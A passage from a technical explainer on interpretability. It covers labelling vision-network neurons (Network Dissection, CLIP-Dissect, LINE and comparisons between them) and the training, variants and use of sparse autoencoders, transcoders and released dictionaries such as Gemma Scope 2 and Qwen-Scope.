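| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
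| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Labels in the early layers were mostly colours and textures, while objects and parts became common in the last layer. Even in that layer, people rejected more than a quarter of the automatic labels.

Bau and colleagues compared networks by their number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that at least one unit in a layer matched. ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more than networks trained on objects, perhaps because recognising a kitchen requires recognising several things in it. A network trained to colour in black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input had no colour.

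The ranking by architecture partly reflects width, because a layer with more units has more chances to match something. In the extended study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) divided the count by the number of units, and VGG ranked first.

### The rotation test

We would learn little about neurons from these labels if any direction in the layer could be labelled as easily. This was plausible because Christian Szegedy and colleagues had reported in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013) that single units were no more meaningful than random combinations of units.

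Bau and colleagues took the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and multiplied each activation vector by a random rotation matrix, so that every new coordinate was a mixture of all 256 units. The rotation lost no information, since later layers could undo it, but the number of unique detectors fell by 80 percent. Larger partial rotations reduced the number more than smaller ones.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks and saw a large drop in both. They also retrained the top layers of a network, reaching 51.7 percent accuracy with rotated activations and 51.9 percent with unrotated ones. Rotation therefore made the layer much harder to label but barely affected how well it worked.

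Some of the mixtures had convincing top images. For "head", the top images of a rotated coordinate were highly consistent, and the poorer match was visible only in the score over the whole dataset. Szegedy and colleagues had judged directions by their top images, which may be why they saw no difference.

The random-rotation test is good evidence that neurons are a privileged basis in these networks. It doesn't show that they are the best directions available, because it compares them only with typical directions, not with the unusual ones that dictionary learning is designed to find.

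Zhou and colleagues also took a network trained on objects, retrained it on scenes, and compared the labels before and after. Of the 256 units, 139 kept their concept. Among the 117 that changed, the old and new concepts had a similar shape in 47 cases, a similar texture in 31, similar colours in 18 and a similar type of object in 13. The other 8 showed no clear resemblance. This fits Cammarata's claim that neurons acquire new meanings from related old ones, although "similar" is a broad category and these units swapped one label for another instead of accumulating several.

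### Richer labels

Network Dissection gives each unit one concept from a fixed list, and later methods relax one or other of those limits.

Net2Vec, which Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi introduced in 2018, starts with a concept, such as "dog", and learns a weight for every unit in a layer so that the weighted sum of their activations picks out that concept as well as possible. Most concepts needed several units, and units often helped with several concepts. Single units can therefore match concepts better than random directions do and still capture only part of a concept.

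Compositional explanations (Mu and Andreas, 2020) label one unit at a time, but the label can be a logical formula such as "cat OR dog". A longer formula nearly always fits better, so it is hard to decide how long the formula should be. A later version divides the unit's activation range into five bands and finds a formula for each, so weak responses are described too.

MILAN (2022) replaced the concept list with written descriptions. Its developers collected human descriptions of image regions that activate units and trained a small captioning network to write new ones.

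CLIP-Dissect (2023) labels neurons using CLIP, whose image and text encoders turn pictures and phrases into comparable vectors. It needs neither masks nor human descriptions. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025), an adaptation for breast X-rays, describes the steps. The user chooses a set of images and a list of concepts, and CLIP scores how well each concept fits each image. The method then records each neuron's activations on the same images and labels the neuron with the concept whose scores are most similar to those activations.

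The concept list can be any list of phrases, which is convenient but risky. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) relabelled the neurons of a ResNet-50 using 100 resampled sets of images to find which labels persisted. CLIP-Dissect tended to assign abstract labels, including "fostering" and "bibliographic". A label can evidently be stable without helping anyone predict which photographs will activate the neuron.

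Newer systems propose and test labels much as a person would. MAIA (2024) is a language-model agent that can inspect a unit's top images, generate new ones and edit existing ones. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler loop. A language model suggests a new concept based on the scores of those already tried, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's average response to them becomes the concept's score. For one neuron, the starting list gave "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop then found "weightlifting", which activated the neuron more strongly.

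For an average of 25 percent of neurons, the label LINE chose was not on the starting list. This is a fair measure of how much a fixed list of 1,000 object names misses. The loop can also miss a label when nothing on the starting list is close to it, as happened with "graduation attire" for one unit.

### Which method labels best

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared methods by how closely a neuron's activation correlated, across all the images, with the presence of the concept in its label. They first used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to estimate whether the concept was present. They then paid people to judge this for the five best methods, using 100 neurons from each of two networks.

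| Method | SigLIP, ResNet-50 | SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | People, ResNet-50 | People, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.185 | 0.150 | 0.123 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.134 | 0.126 | 0.077 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.105 | 0.158 | 0.067 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.122 | 0.094 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.034 | not tested | not tested |
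| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.019 | not tested | not tested |

Linear Explanations describes a neuron as a weighted sum such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", though in this comparison it was limited to one concept. INVERT uses the dataset's own class names, and Describe-and-Dissect uses language models to summarise captions of the top-activating image crops. Linear Explanations had an unfair advantage in the SigLIP columns because it uses SigLIP to help choose its labels. It also came first with human judges, which is more persuasive. Oikarinen and colleagues think it won because it fits the neuron's whole range of activations, while most of the other methods focus on the highest ones.

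Network Dissection may be better than its ranking here suggests. Its dataset, Broden, lacks the animal species that neurons in the late layers of ImageNet models respond to, and the method needs a grid of activations, which these vision-transformer neurons don't provide.

All the scores are low, so one-word labels are evidently rough summaries, whichever method produces them. Even a correlation of 0.297 leaves more than 90 percent of the variation in a neuron's activation unexplained. When Linear Explanations was allowed to use about two concepts per neuron, that score rose to 0.349.

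The newest comparison, by Zaigrajew and colleagues, comes from the work that introduced LINE and covers 100 neurons from each of six trained networks. Its main score is the chance that a generated picture of the labelled concept activates the neuron more than a control image does. LINE averaged 0.95, CLIP-Dissect 0.84, INVERT 0.82 and Describe-and-Dissect 0.76, though a software bug lowered Describe-and-Dissect's scores on two networks. LINE also uses generated pictures to search for labels, which suits it to this test. On a correlation measure that doesn't use generated pictures, LINE scored about twice as high as CLIP-Dissect and INVERT but only slightly higher than Describe-and-Dissect. The comparison did not include Linear Explanations or MAIA, so the winners of the two comparisons have not been tested against each other.

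### Intervening on units and images

Researchers can test whether the network uses a unit by setting the unit's output to zero. According to *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), earlier researchers had found that removing units selective for one class reduced overall accuracy no more than removing other units did, and had questioned whether selective units matter.

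Overall accuracy turns out to be the wrong thing to measure. In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues removed units from a 512-unit layer of a scene classifier and tested how well it could tell ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing gives 50 percent:

| Units removed | Ski-resort accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% |

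Removing the top 20 lowered accuracy over all 365 scene types only slightly, from 53.3 to 52.6 percent, because the damage was confined to a few classes.

The four most important units had the labels snow, mountains, houses and trees. This gives the labels some support, but Bau and colleagues chose the units by how much removing them damaged performance, so the experiment mainly shows that the class depends on few units. Their work on an image generator tests the labels more directly, because they chose those units by label. Removing 20 "tree" units from a network that generates images of churches erased more than half of the tree pixels and left other objects intact. Where a tree had hidden part of a building, the network filled in the building.

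One can also test a label by editing the image. Zaigrajew and colleagues had a generative model erase the labelled object from a photograph and keep the rest of the scene. When the model erased the volcano or the steam train, the matching neuron's activation dropped to nearly zero. The editing sometimes fails or leaves artefacts, so a label may still be right even if the activation doesn't drop.

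### Whether larger models are easier to read

Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether units might be easier to interpret in larger networks, which have more units and so less need to make features share them. They compared nine models, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Participants studied images that excited a unit strongly and images that excited it least, then chose which of two new images would excite it more. Participants chose correctly about 80 percent of the time for every model. They did slightly worse on the newest architectures than on GoogLeNet, which was nearly a decade old.

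Even the 80 percent figure overstates how interpretable the models are, because the new images came from the extremes of each unit's range. When Zimmermann and colleagues drew them from the 99th percentile instead, performance dropped sharply. With synthesised images as the guide, it fell nearly to chance. People could recognise what activated a unit most strongly but understood the rest of its behaviour poorly. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness in written labels.

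The test has since come into question. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) reran it for two of the models, replacing the strongly activating images with uninformative ones. People should then have scored 50 percent, but they scored 60.0 percent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32, apparently by working out what the unit did not respond to. ResNet-50 had originally scored higher, at 83 percent to 80, but ViT-B/32 is ahead when the scores are measured from the new baselines, by about 27 points to 23. ViT-B/32 is also the larger model, which weakens the finding that scale doesn't help, at least until someone measures baselines for the other seven models.

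Colin and colleagues then designed a test without that loophole, in which people click where they expect a unit to respond in a new image. They used it to test latents from learned dictionaries, instead of neurons, in six vision transformers. A model trained on labelled images scored 86, where chance is 50. Four general-purpose models of similar size scored between 71 and 80, and better performance on visual tasks did not predict a higher score.

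Computed measures give different results. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scored how clear and how mixed each unit's example images were, and checked the scores against human judgements. Vision transformers usually scored worse, but so did smaller and less accurate convolutional networks. Network Dissection had also found more concepts in deeper convolutional networks. More capable models may therefore have more readable units within one family of architectures, but not across families.

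How concentrated a unit's response is within the image might better predict how easy the unit is to interpret. Across the six models Colin and colleagues studied, units were much easier to interpret in models with more compact responses (a rank correlation of 0.91). Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar relationship among individual neurons and found nothing reliable. Six models is a small sample, and the models differ in many other ways, so compactness may only be correlated with whatever makes a unit interpretable.

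## Training a sparse autoencoder, step by step

Researchers who label a network's own neurons are limited to the units that training produced. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a new set of units to label instead. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vectors, each from a few entries, called latents, of a large dictionary.

### From image patches to language models

SAEs grew out of sparse coding, which describes each piece of data as a sum of a few dictionary entries. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) traces sparse coding to 1993, when Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang used dictionaries with more entries than the data had dimensions. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed how to learn the dictionary from the data. The entries they learned from natural images resembled the patterns that simple cells in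 the visual cortex respond to.

In 2018 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues applied sparse coding to word embeddings, where it separated the senses of ambiguous words such as "tie". Zeyu Yun and colleagues extended the method to transformer activations in 2021. In 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge proposed SAEs as a way to take features out of superposition. In autumn 2023 separate papers by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues and by Bricken and colleagues reported that SAEs found interpretable directions in language models.

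An alternative to using a sparse autoencoder is to train the language model itself so that its neurons never mix meanings. Bricken and colleagues tried this, including with models in which only one neuron fires at a time. Such models have no superposition, but their neurons still had several meanings. This can happen with four equally common features, each followed by its own next token, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model predicts that case perfectly and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the neuron that mixes meanings.

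Bricken and colleagues also tried several classic dictionary-learning methods before settling on SAEs. Even when the directions are known, finding the sparsest set of strengths that rebuilds a vector is a very hard search problem. SAEs avoid the search by computing all the strengths in one pass, so they can handle billions of vectors. A powerful search might also recover features that the language model cannot read. This is less of a concern with an SAE because it has about the same computing power as one of the model's own MLP layers.

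### Collecting the activation vectors

An SAE learns from the activation vectors at one place in the model. Bricken and colleagues wanted to explain an MLP layer, so they used its neurons' values just after the ReLU. Gao and colleagues used the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, reasoning that a late layer should hold many features without yet being specialised for predicting the next token. Tracing a computation through a model requires dictionaries for many layers. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs at three sites in every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP.

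Reconstruction error harms the model more at some sites than at others, but the evidence conflicts on which site is worst. McDougall and colleagues found that replacing activations with their reconstructions increased the model's loss most in the residual stream. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that attention outputs were worst in two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Part of the disagreement may arise because McDougall and colleagues read the attention output before its final linear step, while He, Wang and colleagues read it afterwards.

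The next step is to choose the text. Bricken and colleagues ran 40 million passages through their model, kept the vectors for 250 tokens from each, and shuffled them so that every batch of 8,192 vectors came from varied text. They never repeated a vector, which they found important for good results. The passages also need to be long enough. Gao and colleagues used only 64 tokens at a time and warn that this may be too few for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour to appear. For chat models, McDougall and colleagues collected user prompts, had the models answer them, and trained on the conversations.

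The vectors then need rescaling, because their typical length can vary by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. McDougall and colleagues divide all the vectors at a site by one constant, so that the average squared length is 1, and build that constant into the finished SAE. Gao and colleagues instead subtract each vector's own mean and scale it to length 1, so that every token counts equally. A few vectors, often those for the first token of a passage, are so long that they could dominate training. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs for Alibaba's models, leaves these out.

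### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of strengths f, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation of x:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + Df

E and D are matrices of learned weights, and b and c are lists of learned constants. The columns of D are the dictionary's directions d₁ to dₙ, and the reconstruction error r is x − x̂. With 512 neurons and 4,096 latents, E and D each have about two million weights.

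Bricken and colleagues advise against using the same weights for the encoder, which detects latents, and the decoder, which rebuilds the input from them. Sharing weights would save memory, but the encoder has to cancel out interference from similar latents and the decoder does not. In a replication that accompanies their work, Neel Nanda found that the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder weights was only 0.5, where 1 means they point the same way. Gao and colleagues start the two sets of weights in the same directions and let them diverge during training.

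Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active latents and is weighted by λ. Without some pressure towards sparsity, an SAE with more latents than dimensions could reconstruct x perfectly from meaningless directions. A value of λ from one paper may not suit another, because some researchers sum the squared error over the coordinates and others, including Bricken and colleagues, average it.

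Each direction must also keep a length of 1. Otherwise training could double every direction and halve every strength, which would halve the penalty without changing x̂. Bricken and colleagues therefore rescale the columns of D after each update.

### How the loss can merge two features

This loss does not always reward a dictionary for separating features. Take λ = 0.1 and two of the directions used earlier to illustrate interference, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), which are 120 degrees apart. An input that contains both features at strength 1 has the activation vector d₁ + d₂ = (0.5, 0.866), which also has length 1.

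A dictionary with one latent for each feature can rebuild this vector exactly, with both strengths at 1 and a penalty of 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.20. A dictionary with a single latent along d₁ + d₂ also rebuilds it exactly, with one strength of 1 and a penalty of 0.10. If the features were "French" and "legal text", the dictionary with the lower penalty would have a latent for French legal text, and the "French" latent would not activate on a French contract.

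The reduction in the penalty grows as the angle between the two directions widens, and is zero only if they are identical. For perpendicular features, d₁ + d₂ has length 1.41, so the merged latent has a penalty of 0.14 instead of 0.20.

Merging can raise the loss if the dictionary has too few latents. Suppose it has only two and replaces d₂ with the merged direction. After training has adjusted the strengths, the loss on an input with both features falls by about 0.09, but the loss on an input with feature 2 alone rises by 0.70, because neither latent can rebuild it well. Merging therefore lowers the average loss only if the pair occurs more than seven or eight times as often as feature 2 alone. A dictionary with a spare latent can keep all three directions, and then merging lowers the loss however rare the pair is.

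McDougall and colleagues note that SAEs have made such compositions in toy models. Their list of open problems includes the extent to which this happens in real models and how to prevent it.

### Dead latents and when to stop

Some latents stop firing during training. With ReLU, a latent that never fires gets no signal about how to change, so it stays dead and wastes space. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90 percent of latents die when they did nothing to prevent it. An SAE for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet finished training with 12 million live latents out of 34 million.

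Bricken and colleagues revive dead latents at four points early in training. They sample inputs that the SAE reconstructs poorly, favouring those with the largest errors, and reset each dead latent to point in the direction of one of these inputs. They give the reset latent small encoder weights so that it fires weakly at first and disturbs the other latents less. This works better than restarting the latents at random, though it causes sudden jumps in the loss.

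Gao and colleagues use a smoother method, called AuxK. At each step, it takes the reconstruction error r left by the live latents and asks the dead ones to rebuild it:

L_aux = ‖r − r̂‖²

Here r̂ is the reconstruction of the remaining error from the dead latents, usually the 512 that respond most strongly. Adding this auxiliary loss to the main loss with a weight of 1/32 gives the dead latents a training signal and increases computation by about 10 percent. When the encoder and decoder also started with matching directions, only 7 percent of latents in the largest SAE were dead.

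Deciding when to stop training is harder, because a lower loss doesn't always mean a better dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an unlimited dictionary could store a separate direction for every possible activation vector, which would give no error with only one active latent at a time but explain nothing. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of quality but didn't find one, so they monitored the reconstruction error and how often each latent fired, and read samples of the inputs on which latents fired. Latents that fired on about one token in ten million almost never made sense, so a growing number of them was a warning sign.

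Larger dictionaries need more training text. Gao and colleagues found that, on GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for the loss to level off grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. Doubling the dictionary therefore takes about 57 percent more tokens.

### Ways of enforcing sparsity

The L1 penalty makes feature strengths come out too low, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose an input contains one feature at strength 1 and the dictionary has exactly the right direction. With λ = 0.1, the loss is (1 − f)² + 0.1f, which is lowest at f = 0.95. The penalty takes the same 0.05 off every strength, so a feature at strength 0.1 loses half its value and one at 0.05 drops to zero.

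The alternatives try to limit how many latents are active without making the active ones weaker. In this table, zᵢ is the encoder's value for latent i before any cut-off:

| Method | Strength of latent i | What controls sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | zᵢ if positive, otherwise 0 | Penalty on total strength |
| Gated | zᵢ if positive and the gate gᵢ is above 0, otherwise 0 | L1 penalty on the gates only |
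| JumpReLU | zᵢ if above a learned threshold θᵢ, otherwise 0 | Penalty on the number of active latents |
| TopK | zᵢ if among the k largest for this input, otherwise 0 | The choice of k |
| BatchTopK | zᵢ if among the B × k largest in a batch of B inputs, otherwise 0 | The choice of k, as an average |

*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Gated SAE as using a second set of encoder weights to compute the gates. The penalty can then switch a latent off without affecting the strength of latents that stay on.

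JumpReLU directly penalises L0, the number of active latents. Moving a threshold slightly usually changes nothing and occasionally switches a latent on or off, so the usual gradient doesn't work for adjusting the threshold. Training instead uses an approximate gradient, calculated from values close to the threshold.

TopK has no penalty to tune, but it allows the same number of latents for every token, which Gao and colleagues think is probably not ideal. BatchTopK, from 2024, lets the number vary between tokens. Suppose k is 2 and the encoder's values are 5, 4, 3 and 0.1 for one token and 2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 for another. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token, and 2 and 0.2 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values across both tokens, which are 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the more complicated first token gets three latents and the simpler second token gets one.

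Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by keeping the same latents active and adjusting their strengths to minimize error. The strengths tended to rise in ReLU SAEs, as expected if the penalty had pushed them down, but not in TopK SAEs. Even after this correction, the ReLU SAEs reconstructed the activations less well than the TopK ones, so shrinkage explains only part of TopK's advantage.

TopK also outperformed Gated SAEs and an early threshold method in that comparison, but McDougall and colleagues consider JumpReLU slightly better than the other approaches. The threshold method that Gao and colleagues tested used an L1 penalty, so their result does not cover JumpReLU in its current form. Each group also favours a method that its own members developed. None of these methods removes the incentive to merge features. Under JumpReLU, one active latent still incurs a smaller penalty than two,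 and under TopK, merging two features into one latent leaves room for another latent to be active.

### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE rebuilds the vector it receives. A transcoder has the same structure, but it learns to predict an MLP's output y from the MLP's input x:

f = ReLU(Ex + c)

ŷ = b + Df

The training error is ‖y − ŷ‖². Each transcoder latent has a pattern it detects in the MLP's input and a direction it adds to the MLP's output. It therefore describes a small part of what the layer does, whereas an SAE latent describes what is present at one point. This is useful for tracing a computation because, if the attention patterns stay fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder latent on a later one is linear, which makes it much easier to calculate.

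Part of what an MLP does may be a simple linear change that needs no latents. A skip transcoder, Nora Belrose's idea from *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), handles this part separately by adding a term Sx to ŷ, where S is another learned matrix. McDougall and colleagues found that adding this term reduced the error at the same L0.

Transcoders don't always reproduce a model's behaviour as well as SAEs do. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the predecessor of Gemma Scope 2, compared the two on Gemma 2 2B and found that transcoders increased the model's loss more than SAEs on the MLP output did at the same L0. The researchers could not rule out mistakes in their implementation. According to the title of Belrose's paper, transcoders are more interpretable than SAEs. Both results could be right, because a latent can be easy to describe even if the dictionary leaves a lot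 out.

A crosscoder rebuilds several activation vectors from one shared list of strengths. For layers 1 to m, it computes

f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + … + Eₘxₘ + c)

x̂ⱼ = bⱼ + Dⱼf

and adds up the errors over all the layers. Separate SAEs might list a feature once for each layer it passes through, but a crosscoder can give it one latent with a direction in each layer. The vectors can also come from two models, such as a base model and its chat version. A latent with a long direction in the chat model and almost none in the base model then suggests something that the extra training added.

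Cross-layer transcoders combine the two ideas by predicting the MLP outputs of many layers from the MLP inputs. They take a lot of compute to train because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues trained them only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. They found that explaining a prediction took fewer latents with cross-layer transcoders than with separate ones. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) proposes dividing the active latents dynamically among the layers' transcoders.

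### The one-layer model of 2023

Bricken and colleagues chose a very small language model, with one attention block and one MLP of 512 neurons, because it and its dictionaries took little compute to train. They trained the model on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, and trained SAEs on about 8 billion activation vectors. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents. Most of the analysis used one with 4,096, of which 168 were dead and 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million.

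Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, scored latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The scale went up to 14, and higher scores went to specific explanations that fitted both the inputs that activated the unit and the tokens it made more likely. The samples covered each unit's whole activation range, because many neurons that respond to several things seem to respond to only one at their highest activations. Over 412 samples from 162 units, the median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about the typical neuron. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it depends on the judgement of one author.

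One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent fired. That share was 98 percent when the latent fired strongly and 25 percent when it was barely active. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When Bricken and colleagues trained the language model again from a different random start, a new SAE contained a latent whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the original.

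They also shuffled the model's weights and trained an SAE on the result. A language model scored written explanations by how well they predicted when each latent fired, and the median score was higher for the shuffled model than for the real one. The shuffled model had more latents that fired on just one token, and such latents are trivial to explain. A high explanation score is therefore not enough to show that a dictionary has found something the model learned. Jermyn's ratings, which were also based on each latent's effect on the output, favoured the real model.

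The dictionary recovered 79 percent of the MLP's contribution to the model's predictions, meaning that replacing the MLP's activations with their reconstructions worsened those predictions 21 percent as much as setting the activations to zero. The largest dictionary recovered 94.5 percent.

### Sixteen million latents on GPT-4

To test whether the method would work on a much larger model, Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small and on a series of models that included GPT-4. They trained the largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens.

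They measured the error as a fraction of what would remain if the SAE always predicted the average activation vector. For GPT-4, the error after full training followed this formula, where n is the number of latents, k is the number active, and log is the natural logarithm:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 log k − 0.017 log n − 0.042 log k log n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k)

Only the first part depends on n. With k = 32, it shrinks by about 11 percent each time the dictionary doubles. Going from 131,072 latents to about a million lowers the total error from 0.42 to 0.36. The second part stays at about 0.20 however many latents are added. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain noise or other structure that a sparse dictionary can't capture. The formula comes from smaller SAEs, because training the one with 16 million latents until its loss levelled off would have taken too much compute.

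When that SAE's reconstructions replaced the original activations in GPT-4, GPT-4's predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with 10 percent of its computing power. By the measure Bricken and colleagues used, the same SAE recovered 98.2 percent of the loss. That measure uses a residual stream set to zero as its baseline, which damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well.

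Larger dictionaries generally did better on the other tests too. On GPT-2 small, removing one latent affected the equivalent of 10 to 14 percent of the possible output tokens, while removing one coordinate of the residual stream affected 60 percent. But when Gao and colleagues looked at random activations instead of the strongest ones, many latents had no single clear meaning, especially in GPT-4.

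### Current practice

The large releases of 2025 and 2026 have dropped the L1 penalty. Qwen-Scope uses TopK with AuxK, much as Gao and colleagues did. McDougall and colleagues use JumpReLU with a penalty that pulls the number of active latents towards a target T:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(2/T)(L0 − T)²

They add a penalty for latents that fire too often, which removed all those active on more than 10 percent of tokens. They also adjust a few of the finished SAEs to preserve the language model's predictions as well as its activations. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, the SAEs also use Matryoshka training, in which the first part of the dictionary must work on its own as a smaller dictionary.

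New SAE designs may arrive more slowly, at least from Google. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that the team has given lower priority to fundamental research on tools like SAEs.

### Using a released dictionary

Most people who want a dictionary don't need to train one. These are two of the largest public sets:

| | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 3 at 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B parameters | Three Qwen3 and four Qwen3.5 models, from 1.7B to 35B |
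| Versions | Base and chat | Base, except Qwen3.5-27B (chat) |
| SAE sites | Attention output, MLP output and residual stream, every layer | Residual stream, every layer |
| Latents | 16,000 or 256,000; up to 1 million in four layers | 32,000 to 128,000 |
| Average L0 | 10 to 150 | 50 or 100 |
| Other types | Transcoders, crosscoders, some cross-layer transcoders | None |
| Licence | CC-BY-4.0 | Qwen's own licence |

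CC-BY-4.0 allows commercial use with attribution, but Qwen's licence needs checking first. A group of researchers trained JumpReLU SAEs on the chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and part of 8B, and in June 2026 they promised to release them within months. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B under the Apache 2.0 licence and for Qwen3 under the MIT licence.

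The website Neuronpedia lets people browse latents and the text that activates them without downloading anything. Some of its tools don't cover every release. For example, users can't search for latents on its *Qwen Scope* page by running new text through the model. People who want to run a dictionary themselves can load one with the software library SAELens, as Google's *Gemma Scope 2* model card explains.

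A dictionary can load without an error message and still be the wrong one. Four of the seven Qwen-Scope models have activation vectors of 2,048 numbers, so an SAE made for one will accept vectors from another and return nonsense. The model's exact name, version (base or chat), site and layer all have to match those the SAE was trained on. Layer numbers are easy to get wrong because Gemma Scope 2 counts from 0 and Qwen-Scope's list of layers starts at 1. An SAE trained on rescaled vectors may also need its input rescaled in the same way, though Gemma Scope 2 needs no rescaling.

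A short test will catch most of these errors. Run some ordinary text through the model, leave out special tokens such as the one that marks the start of a passage, and compute the average L0. Sparsity varies between layers even within a release. The first Gemma Scope transcoders that *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) selected, for example, had average L0 values from 70 to 115, which their file names record. A result far from the published value suggests a mismatch. This check doesn't work for TopK, which keeps k latents even when the input is wrong, so it is better to measure the fraction of variance unexplained as well:

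FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation vector. An FVU near 0 means the reconstruction is accurate, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than always outputting x̄. The last measurement is how much the model's loss rises when the reconstructions replace the real activations. It is needed because even a small reconstruction error can remove information the model uses.

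These measurements are worth repeating on the text the dictionary is meant to explain. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned their SAEs on conversations, even though they cite earlier work in which SAEs for base models usually carried over to chat models without many new latents. If a base-model dictionary has low error on web pages but much higher error on chat transcripts, a version trained on chat is the safer choice.

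## Choosing size and sparsity, and the faults that follow

Anyone who trains a dictionary, or picks one from a release, has to choose its width, which is the number of latents n, and its L0, which is the average number of latents active at one position. Raising either one lowers the reconstruction error. A wider dictionary can represent finer distinctions, but it needs more training text and has more entries to describe. A higher L0 makes explanations longer, since a token might involve 200 entries instead of 20.

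Dictionary size and sparsity also change what the latents mean, so they can't be chosen on budget alone. Widening a dictionary reduces one fault but worsens another, and settings that give a low error can still produce directions that match nothing in the model.

### Splitting

As a dictionary grows, several narrower latents often replace a broad one. This is called feature splitting. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a single latent for Base64 text in a smaller dictionary, but separate latents for digits, letters and encoded ASCII text in a larger one.

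*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows why an L1 penalty leads to this. The penalty is larger when two latents together rebuild an input than when one latent points straight at it, as in the earlier example of French legal text. With enough latents, the dictionary with the lowest penalty has a latent for every distinct direction in the data. Under the loss used earlier, an extra latent can reduce the total as long as some activation vector has a leftover error longer than λ/2, which is 0.05 when λ = 0.1. Real data will nearly always contain such a vector, so there is no natural width at which splitting stops.

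Splitting may do little harm. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one latent for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for an upper-case "L", and for some purposes that is the more useful pair. They detect splits by training a probe on the single best latent for a concept, then on the best two. If the F1 score jumps, the concept was split. (F1 combines precision, the share of activations that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that are caught.)

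Broad latents that disappear as a dictionary widens may return at larger widths. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 percent of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary. The best latent for the prefix "a" became worse at middle widths and then recovered at the largest ones. Peng and colleagues had allowed the wider dictionaries more active latents, and when they allowed the smaller ones as many, the dip disappeared. Too tight a limit on L0 therefore seems to cause much of the splitting. This has not been tested on the token-by-token activations of a chat model.

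### Absorption

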